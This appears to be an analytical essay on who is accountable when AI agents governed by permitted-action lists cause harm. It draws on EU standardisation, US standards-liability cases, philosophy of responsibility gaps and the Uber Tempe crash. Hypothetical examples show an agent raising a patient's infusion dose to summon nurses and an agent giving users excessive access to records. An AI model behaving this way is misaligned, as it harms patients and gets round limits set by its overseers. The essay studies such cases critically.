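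Trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses each have an organisation with a legal right to take part and some EU funding, but no vote. The union federation ETUC receives about €366,000 a year for its work on all European standards, including those on AI. Hallensleben accepted that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". The groups do hold some important positions, with the small-business organisation leading the working group on risk and quality management and ETUC leading the one on inclusiveness.

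### Who can question the committee

The Commission comes closest to being JTC 21's forum, in Bovens's sense. Seven of its officials are registered observers on the committee. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard. If it does cite one, the European Parliament and member states can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the law's objectives, so a badly chosen number could be within the committee's discretion.

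Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was secretive and unbalanced. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the inquiry concerned how well the Commission supervised them. In a May 2026 letter, the Ombudsman stressed that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She considered the Commission's review meaningful but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open.

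The complainant had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a fair reason to let those companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs the committee's members. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing the committee's composition and documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, though a list of names and employers would reduce their sales very little.

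Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have brought standards closer to ordinary law. In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a youth centre in Dublin had cracked because the crushed stone beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the stone's supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. It also held that the Irish court did not have to presume the stone fit for use when deciding the contract dispute.

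The judges did not rule on whether a court could strike down a harmonised standard. The Commission's decision to cite a standard would be a clearer target for someone who thought the standard unsafe. Individuals can rarely challenge such decisions directly, so a patient would probably have to raise the point in a national court and ask it to refer the question. Even a successful challenge would only remove the standard's legal effect and would not make whoever wrote it compensate anyone.

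In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four toy safety standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. The Commission accepts that the ruling covers standards it has cited. These should now include EN 18286, although a retailer's catalogue offered it for sale as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission does not accept that the ruling covers drafts or minutes, on the grounds that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. A patient can therefore ask to read the final rule but not to find out who proposed it or which alternatives the committee rejected.

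In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", technical rules it adopts itself when standards are not ready. If it used them, the public could hold it responsible for the text. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans at that stage to write any common specifications for the AI Act.

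### American standards for agents

The United States is at an earlier stage with AI agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. In January 2026, the centre asked for information on how to secure agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). In February, it launched a wider programme, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NIST will support industry-led standards, help develop open-source protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and fund or carry out research on agents' security and identity.

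NIST also sought comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation. This work could matter most for lists of permitted actions. A good standard could address the problem that Elsayed and Jones heard about in healthcare, where an agent gave every user its creator's access to patient records, but a poor one could lead thousands of products to make the same mistake.

NIST's announcement gives industry the leading role and lists "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims. The agency promised public consultations and listening sessions but did not say how it would weigh companies' interests against those of people whom agents might harm. Its standards are generally voluntary, though customers and government departments can require them in contracts.

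### When an injured person sues

American courts have disagreed for decades about whether someone injured by a product can sue the body that wrote its standard. In *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990), a man was severely injured when he dived into a home swimming pool. The pool's builder had followed the minimum standards of the institute, a trade association. The Alabama Supreme Court held that by choosing to write safety standards, the institute had taken on a duty to write them with reasonable care, because it could foresee that builders would rely on them and that a bad standard might injure swimmers. The court allowed the claim to go ahead but did not find that the institute had been careless.

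In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict that assigned the association 30% of the fault for a man's HIV infection. He contracted the virus from a transfusion during heart surgery in 1984, before blood banks had a direct test for it. An indirect test could have excluded some high-risk donors, but the association had not recommended it. The association inspected and accredited blood banks, and regulators deferred to its standards. In the court's view, it had sought responsibility for the safety of the blood supply.

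Other courts have found no duty. In *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), a New Jersey trial court dismissed a diver's claim against the same pool institute that later lost in Alabama, because the institute could not force its members to follow its standards. In *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises* (1985), a tyre exploded and killed a man after someone fitted it to a wheel half an inch too large. A New York court held that the association that published tyre and wheel dimensions did not control the manufacturers. An Illinois appeals court reached a similar result in *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber* (1999), in which roof trusses had collapsed on carpenters.

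The association's control over blood banks explains *Snyder* fairly well, since a bank that ignored the association risked losing its accreditation. Control doesn't explain why the pool institute won in New Jersey and lost in Alabama, because it had much the same power over builders in both cases. The Alabama judges thought it was enough that builders foreseeably relied on the standard. That seems the better view when few builders have the means to run their own diving tests. A claimant must still prove that a better standard would have prevented the injury, which is difficult if builders were free to ignore it.

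JTC 21 would be a mixed case under these tests. CEN and CENELEC don't inspect AI companies, so they have little direct control over them. But companies have a strong reason to rely on a standard that brings a legal presumption, and regulators defer to it, as they did to the blood banks' association. European courts don't apply these American precedents, and neither *James Elliott* nor *Public.Resource.Org* gives an injured person a claim against whoever wrote the standard.

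### When a competitor sues

Competitors have fared better. In the early 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Unlike the market leader McDonnell & Miller's product, it included a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about time delays, and the chairman then prepared a reply suggesting that devices with them might be unsafe. ASME sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

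In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable under competition law. ASME had not approved the scheme or profited from it, but its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse and would try harder to do so if it had to pay. This reasoning would also support liability to injured people, although the Court had no reason to decide that.

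Companies can also capture a vote without breaking the standards body's rules. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that an American fire-safety association would approve a plastic rival. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that a steel company that had helped organise this could be liable under competition law. Companies can pack a safety committee in the same way to protect a dangerous product, but the victims are then users rather than a competitor, and they may have no comparable claim.

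### When a certifier misses the danger

A certifier checks whether a company meets a rule, and patients may blame it more readily than whoever wrote the rule. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had the implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that unannounced visits or a check of the company's delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

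In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine business records. But it had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that the implants might not comply. The court left national law to determine whether patients could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021 in a case brought by other women. The EU has since required certifiers of medical devices to carry out unannounced audits.

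An AI agent used in a hospital might well need an outside certifier if it counted as a medical device. After *Schmitt*, an injured patient suing that certifier would have to show that it ignored a warning sign or broke a specific duty. There will be no certifier to sue where the AI Act lets a provider assess its own system.

### Would liability drive volunteers away?

The dissenters in *Hydrolevel* worried about the burden on non-profit bodies that depend on volunteers. A standards body may earn little from a document that thousands of companies use, but it could face a claim over any of those companies' products. If it stopped writing safety standards, companies would be left to set their own limits, and some would set none. Standards writers also cannot foresee every use of their work. The pump engineer, for example, could not have foreseen an AI agent.

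The pool institute's later history gives this argument some support. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeals court upheld a multimillion-dollar verdict against the institute over a teenager's diving injury, and the institute sought bankruptcy protection. But a successor organisation still writes pool standards, and ASME still publishes its boiler code. These two cases suggest that liability need not stop standards from being written, though they cannot show how many experts it deterred or how many standards went unwritten.

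Employers pay many of the volunteers to attend, because a company benefits when a standard resembles what it already does. Fear of lawsuits would probably deter an academic or a patients' group before it deterred Microsoft, which can insure its staff and defend them in court. Personal liability could therefore worsen the capture it was supposed to prevent. Making the body liable, as the Court did in *Hydrolevel*, avoids most of this problem, because the body can buy insurance and recover the cost from the companies that use its standards. In 2004, Congress let standards bodies that notify the authorities of their work avoid triple damages on competition claims, but it did not extend this protection to the companies on their committees.

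Liability might also make standards vaguer. If a committee specifies a pool's depth, an injured diver can challenge that figure. The committee could reduce that risk by telling builders to "assess the depth", which leaves the decision and the blame to them. Vague standards already limit what the AI Act's presumption of conformity can achieve, and fear of lawsuits would give JTC 21 another reason to avoid numerical limits.

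A narrower duty would reduce both problems. A standards body could be liable if it knew of a serious danger, or had received credible evidence of one, and kept the limit without a good reason. It would not have to predict every use, and a volunteer who raised an objection would be protecting the body rather than exposing it to liability. The body would have to record objections and its answers to them, and an injured person would need access to that record. JTC 21's secrecy rules would hinder this, as would the fast-track procedure if the committee had put off its answer until the next version.

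## Can the people who set the list be blamed for harms they did not foresee?

A standards body that ignores credible evidence of a danger deserves blame, but most people who set limits never receive such a warning. The committee that let the hospital's agent raise an infusion by 10% at a time did not know that a patient would die. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether people deserve blame for harm they did not foresee.

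### When a machine keeps learning

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the term with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines keep learning after they leave the factory, so the rules they follow change as they work.
3. Neither the maker nor the user can then predict or control what such a machine does on a particular occasion.
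4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does on that occasion, and nobody else is a better candidate.

In one example, an office tower's lift learns where to wait from how people use it. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The building's owner gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer can point out that the lift has altered its own settings since delivery. The lift learns by trial and error and has to make some errors to improve, so the mistake isn't a defect in the usual sense either.

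In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without an adequate warning, but treats that as a separate matter. In another, he dismisses statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts will run close to their best, because they guarantee nothing about a particular lift. Both points matter for people who write permitted-action lists, because they decide what kinds of action to permit but rarely choose a particular act, and much of what they know in advance is about rates. A hospital that expects one serious overdose in every 10,000 patients and treats 50,000 can expect about five, even though it can't predict which patients will be affected.

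The argument also fits some agents better than others. If the hospital's model doesn't change after installation, its developer can at least test the version that will treat patients, though nobody can predict every step it will take. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, such as those in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, is more like the lift.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

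In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they don't justify the attack. Sparrow asks who should be tried for the war crime.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, the responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. Even without such a warning, an aircraft that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

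Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. The officer who orders the shot accepts that risk. Sparrow objects that a shell does not choose its target. If an aircraft really does choose its target, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision they did not control.

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would gain nothing morally. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow considered the weapons of 2007 still comparable to other long-range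 weapons, so the argument was mainly about what might follow them.

Adding human approval would not necessarily help. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer's identification of friend and foe to decide whether to fire. If the identification is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. A nurse who approves a dose based on the agent's summary of the chart is in much the same position.

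Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this comparison undermines his argument. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and the adults who helped him are responsible for killings by the children his forces abducted and armed. Kony did not need to control each shot to be responsible. Simpson and Müller conclude more generally that it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it.

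This seems right, and it applies directly to people who make a dangerous action available to an agent. But Kony knew that the children would kill people, whereas the hospital committee believed that 10% was safe. The committee's responsibility depends on whether it should have known that 10% was unsafe.

### Controlling kinds of action

A fixed list gives the people who set it a form of control that Matthias mentions only briefly. Some programs solve a maze by trying sequences of moves. The designer limits the moves to "left" and "right", and the program finds a sequence that works. Matthias calls the choice of this "alphabet" a "minimal amount of control".

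Choosing the permitted actions can control much more in a hospital than in a maze, because the people who set the list can sometimes work out the worst those actions could do without predicting what the model will do. If a drug pump enforces a ceiling on the total dose, no sequence of changes can exceed it. If there is no ceiling, simple arithmetic shows how far repeated increases could raise the dose. Neither result depends on how the model learned or why it acts.

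Suppose the pump beeps whenever its rate changes, and nurses respond to the beep faster than to messages. The agent starts raising the dose slightly whenever it needs a nurse. No committee could reasonably have predicted that. But a ceiling would have limited the dose whatever the agent's reason for raising it, so a committee that left out the ceiling can't excuse the overdose by saying it didn't foresee the reason.

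This response to Matthias works only when the people who set the list can put a limit on what an action does. A rise in the infusion rate has a measurable maximum, but a message to a nurse could persuade the nurse to do almost anything, and browser access has no measurable maximum either. For those permissions, the people who set the list control very little about the particular harm, and Matthias's argument is much stronger. They still control whether to grant the permission, so if nobody could say how bad the worst outcome might be, they should be able to explain why the agent needed the permission anyway.

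### Blame for the risk and blame for the death

Two hospitals could have the same list, the same model and equally careless committees. At one, the agent raises a patient's dose ten times in a night and the patient dies, while at the other it happens never to raise a dose more than three times in a row. If people deserve blame only for what they control, the two committees deserve equal blame, because the difference was due to chance. Yet most people would blame the first committee more. Philosophers call this unsolved problem moral luck.

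We can blame both committees for the risk they imposed without solving this problem. A plausible test for also blaming the first committee for the death is whether the patient died from the danger that made the permission careless. An overdose from repeated dose increases meets that test, because a ceiling would have prevented exactly this kind of harm. If a nurse hurrying to answer one of the agent's messages slipped and broke a hip, the injury would fail the test. The permission to send messages would have contributed to it, but the risk of a fall is not what would make that permission careless.

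The committee can still say that it never thought of repeated rises. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes two views of when ignorance is a person's own fault. Michael Zimmerman holds that it must result from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong, such as skipping a check they knew they should make. George Sher holds that a person can be responsible without ever knowing they did wrong, as long as the ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and habits that make them who they are.

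On Zimmerman's view, a pharmacist on the committee who pictured only a single rise, and had no idea that anyone should check for more, would not be to blame. On Sher's view, the pharmacist might be to blame if the oversight came from a habit of not asking how staff would use a figure. Sher's view matches how people usually judge professionals, but it can be harsh on someone whose training never covered the problem.

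The hospital can make the disagreement matter less by requiring every member to confirm, before voting, that they have read an analysis of what happens when the agent repeats each permitted action. A member who confirmed this without reading the analysis would knowingly skip a check, so both views would allow blame. A member who read a competent analysis that missed the danger would have a good excuse.

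### Many hands

More than one person usually contributes to a list. In her 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum observed that organisations often separate the people who make a decision from the people whose actions directly cause the harm. Computing adds to the difficulty because teams write software in pieces and build on code from elsewhere. She worried that when blame is hard to place, people may conclude that nobody is accountable, and then nobody has much reason to be careful. In a 1994 article that Goetze quotes, she described finding "an intricate web of causes and decisions" with no obvious person to step forward.

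At the hospital, the pharmacist knows what dose would harm a patient but thinks of the 10% as a single step. The engineer who enters the figure knows that percentages compound but not how much of the drug is dangerous. As with the lorry drone, the necessary knowledge is split between people. It is hard to blame either of them for the death, and easier to blame whoever arranged the work so that they never discussed the figure, provided that person had the authority to arrange it differently.

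A committee's approval is supposed to bring such knowledge together, but it can make the problem worse. Each member may check less carefully because the others are checking too. If all seven members approve the list, each can truthfully say that voting against it would have changed nothing. A committee can even approve something that none of its members believes is safe. Suppose that three members agree that the agent will be safe only if three conditions hold, and they vote on each condition separately:

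| | The dose steps are small enough | The model reads charts reliably | Nurses respond in time | So is the agent safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pharmacist** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Engineer** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Ward manager** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this case, the majority overrules each member on the subject that member knows best. The members all voted honestly, but none of them endorsed the result. One response is to hold the hospital responsible as a single body, which is the first of Bovens's four approaches. But the members also share some blame for using a voting procedure that let two people outvote the only expert on each subject. Asking each member directly whether the agent was safe would have prevented the approval.

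That one vote made no difference is a weak excuse. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses the example of two assassins who shoot the same victim simultaneously, each with a bullet that would have killed alone. Neither can escape responsibility by pointing to the other. Kiener follows Zimmerman in rejecting the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. Kiener accepts that the degree of responsibility may vary when each person makes only a partial contribution, as committee members do, but each of them still has to answer for the outcome.

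### Tracing harm to someone who understood

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible for the crash, because they chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend this idea from one person's earlier choices to everyone who designs or uses an autonomous system. They require that it always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

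They also require tracking, which means that the system's behaviour must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. The hospital's agent would fail in a similar way if it responded to the word "pain" in a chart whether or not the patient was still in pain.

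This proposal is useful because people can apply it before anyone gets hurt. If no one understands a system well enough to answer for it, whoever deploys it anyway has made an identifiable mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's automated systems will let them do what they should in an emergency. The designers should give the pilot a system that makes this check possible. Likewise, a nurse should be able to find out before a shift whether anyone on the ward can stop the pump.

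It is harder to say how much the person has to understand. Nobody, including the developer's own staff, can explain each step a large model takes, so requiring that would disqualify everyone. Someone can qualify if they need to know only what the system can do and how it tends to fail, and a permitted-action list makes this easier. The pharmacist can fully understand a list of three actions and a ceiling without understanding the model, but would understand much less if the list included a browser.

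An organisation could also formally meet the requirement by naming someone who had only attended a training course. Even a person who does understand the system may have taken every reasonable precaution. Tracing a death to that person shows whom to ask about it, but they may not deserve blame.

### Harm that an acceptable error rate allows

Simpson and Müller use bridges to show how people divide responsibility for a risk that nobody can remove, since any bridge could fall. Public officials set the required strength, engineers build to it, and drivers respect the weight limit. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger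 bridge could do more good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability required of a weapon its tolerance level, and they assign blame according to it. Governments are to blame if they fail to regulate, engineers if they build a weapon less reliable than the required level, and commanders if they use it outside the approved conditions. A weapon that meets the level will still kill some civilians, and those deaths may be nobody's fault. In Simpson and Müller's view, this is acceptable if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

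A low average risk is not enough to meet the first condition. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, and one in 1,000 suffers a serious overdose when nurses manage the pumps, or ten in all. When the agent manages them, the rate falls to one in 9,000 for the 9,000 stronger patients but rises to one in 200 for the 1,000 frail ones. Total overdoses fall from ten to six, but overdoses among frail patients rise from one to five. Simpson and Müller reject trade-offs of this kind because people who impose a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it.

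The second condition, that the risk be as low as is feasible, is also demanding. A dose ceiling would be easy to add to the hospital's list, so a list without one does not meet it. The committee would be at fault for leaving out the ceiling even if the agent caused fewer overdoses than the nurses did.

Officials can knowingly accept a number of deaths and be to blame for none of them, as happens with any rule that allows cars, medicines or surgery. Simpson and Müller leave room for the victims to receive compensation. In practice, though, one death can't show whether a system met its tolerance level. They give the example of the malaria drug mefloquine. If the acceptable rate of hallucinations were one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucination would not show whether the drug exceeded that rate. A bereaved family would need figures for all the agent's patients, and perhaps only the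 hospital has those.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody clearly deserves the blame, someone could agree in advance to accept it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, call their version of this proposal "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing agrees to answer for whatever a military robot does, even if nothing else connects the person to its actions, and receives the prestige of the office in return. At the hospital, the medical director might publicly accept responsibility for every dose the agent gives.

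Sparrow thought it unfair to punish officers for decisions they did not control, but the medical director would have knowingly agreed to it. The agreement could also prevent harm, because a director who expects to lose their job over any overdose has a strong reason to ask whether the list sets a maximum dose. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), adds that companies have to commit to taking responsibility before they release a robot, because afterwards they can point to the lack of any causal link between their decisions and what it did.

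The obvious objection is that accepting blame does not make a person guilty. If someone offers to serve their brother's prison sentence for theft, the brother is still the thief. A director's resignation might satisfy the public while the people who wrote the list carried on as before. The promise to accept blame means even less if the director cannot change the list or would leave with a generous pension. A hospital that took the promise seriously would give the director a veto over every permission and fix the consequences in advance. It would also have to keep investigating everyone else. Otherwise, the director would absorb the blame for others, like the operators Madeleine Clare Elish has documented being blamed when automated systems fail.

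### Apologies and answers

Goetze argues that people should sometimes take responsibility for harm even when they are not to blame. When a child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents apologise and help to clean up, although they did nothing wrong. Parents who merely scolded the child would seem to have misunderstood what being a parent involves. Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data and goals, and decide when training has succeeded. If a system causes harm, they should take responsibility by apologising, explaining what happened, helping the victims and changing the system.

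This fits a permitted-action list at least as well as it fits a model, since the people who wrote the list chose each entry directly. But Goetze also argues that the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. A dedicated pharmacist would then owe the family more than a manager who regarded the committee as a chore. It would make more sense to base the duty on how much each person's choice shaped what happened. An apology that admits no fault can also insult a family who suspect that somebody was careless.

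In earlier work on autonomous weapons, Kiener argued that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm simply by declaring that they are. Critics replied that a declaration can't create responsibility that didn't already exist. In the 2024 paper, Kiener instead argues that the responsibility was there from the start, which avoids this objection.

Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. The parents are entitled to an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the death. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Like strict liability, this does not depend on fault, but the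 person owes an answer rather than money.

By this test, many people have something to answer for when a driverless car is involved in a crash, including engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and the user. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. Questioning everyone is impractical, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. But if one of them volunteers to answer for the crash, the others affected can hold that person answerable without being arbitrary.

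This is also the best defence of Champagne and Tonkens's proposal. A medical director who approved the list would differ from the innocent brother because the director already owed the family an answer, and the agreement only settles who has to answer first.

A duty to answer is much weaker than guilt. At least at first, it treats a committee that carefully studied repeated rises the same as one that never considered them. Kiener responds that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, it would be unclear what blame could add, but also accepts that blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. The second point is more convincing, because families usually want to know whether somebody was careless, and a hospital that learns this can treat the two committees differently.

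Kiener's test also excuses some careless people because they were lucky. In one of Kiener's cases, a user's settings make a car speed up, and a faulty backup system would have done the same if the settings had not. The backup's designer did not cause the crash, so under the test the designer has nothing to answer for. An inquiry meant to protect future passengers should question the designer anyway. Accountability in Bovens's sense would allow that, because a forum can examine how people did their jobs whether or not they caused harm.

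### Whether the gap matters

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but don't consider them a serious problem. Peter Königs argues that people who are negligent, reckless or malicious are still to blame however autonomous the machine is, so a gap can arise only when nobody has behaved badly. In a 2025 paper, Champagne replies that this position contradicts itself because a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is a problem by definition.

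The argument from definition is weak. Nobody may be to blame when an exceptional flood destroys a well-built bridge, and people can accept this without thinking anything has gone wrong morally. Champagne's practical argument is better. If the threat of blame makes people more careful, removing it will make them less careful.

However, Champagne, one of the gap's strongest defenders, applies it only to machines that are autonomous in a strict sense, similar to having free will, and says that nobody has built one yet. If a manufacturer had some input into a particular act, the machine was not truly autonomous. Someone who permits an agent to raise an infusion by 10% has arguably had an input into every increase it makes. On that reading, the gap does not excuse the people who write today's lists.

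The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that accountability gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those left by human soldiers' mistakes. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two kinds of gap cannot be cleanly compared. Heller has a point, since a tired nurse can also give a fatal dose without deserving much blame. But a bad entry on a list can affect every patient on every ward that uses it, whereas a nurse's slip usually affects one. A mistake in the list is also harder to excuse because the hospital has time to examine it beforehand.

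A committee that permits as little as possible to avoid blame may still be blamed for the harm this causes. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, makes a similar argument about military commanders. It argues that when a tightly limited AI system could reduce civilian harm, a commander who chooses a more familiar but less discriminating human process has accepted avoidable deaths, and is not innocent just because he or she refused to use the machine. The argument depends on good evidence that the AI system would do better, which is often missing for a new system. If the hospital had such evidence, a committee that refused to let the agent raise any dose would have to answer to the patients it left in pain.

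## Who has answered when the limits on a system's actions failed?

In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

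One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators cut the flow of cooling water, and much of the early blame went to them. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it holds. Four later failures are a harder test, partly because two of them had no operator at the controls.

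### The braking that Uber suppressed

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

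The car was travelling at 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to expect this.

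About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required hard braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

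If the car had reached 0.71 g of braking, the hardest Uber allowed, the moment the software recognised the danger, simple arithmetic puts its speed when it hit her at less than 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which would have cancelled most of the gain. Someone who reviewed only the one-second pause would have missed the effect of this second limit.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but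 a British research centre that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and kept Volvo's braking on. It also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. The fixes are good evidence that the original choice was bad, because they show Uber could have kept the emergency braking and still tested its cars.

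Few people were in a position to question that choice beforehand. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars but left one person alone to brake in an emergency.

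That person was Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver. According to the NTSB, she spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a different phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight.

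The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision about charges to a neighbouring county. Its attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain why (Jones Day, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests in the state. Nobody faced charges over the braking design. The NTSB could investigate Uber but not punish it, and people suing for damages can't use the agency's reports as evidence.

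Elish's theory fits this outcome well, since the operator has a criminal record and the company does not. It fits less well if a moral crumple zone requires an operator with little control. Vasquez couldn't change the software, but she could have watched the road, and NHPR quotes a prosecutor saying that she had "one job and one job only". But the NTSB cites research consistently finding that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and tend to get worse as the automation improves.

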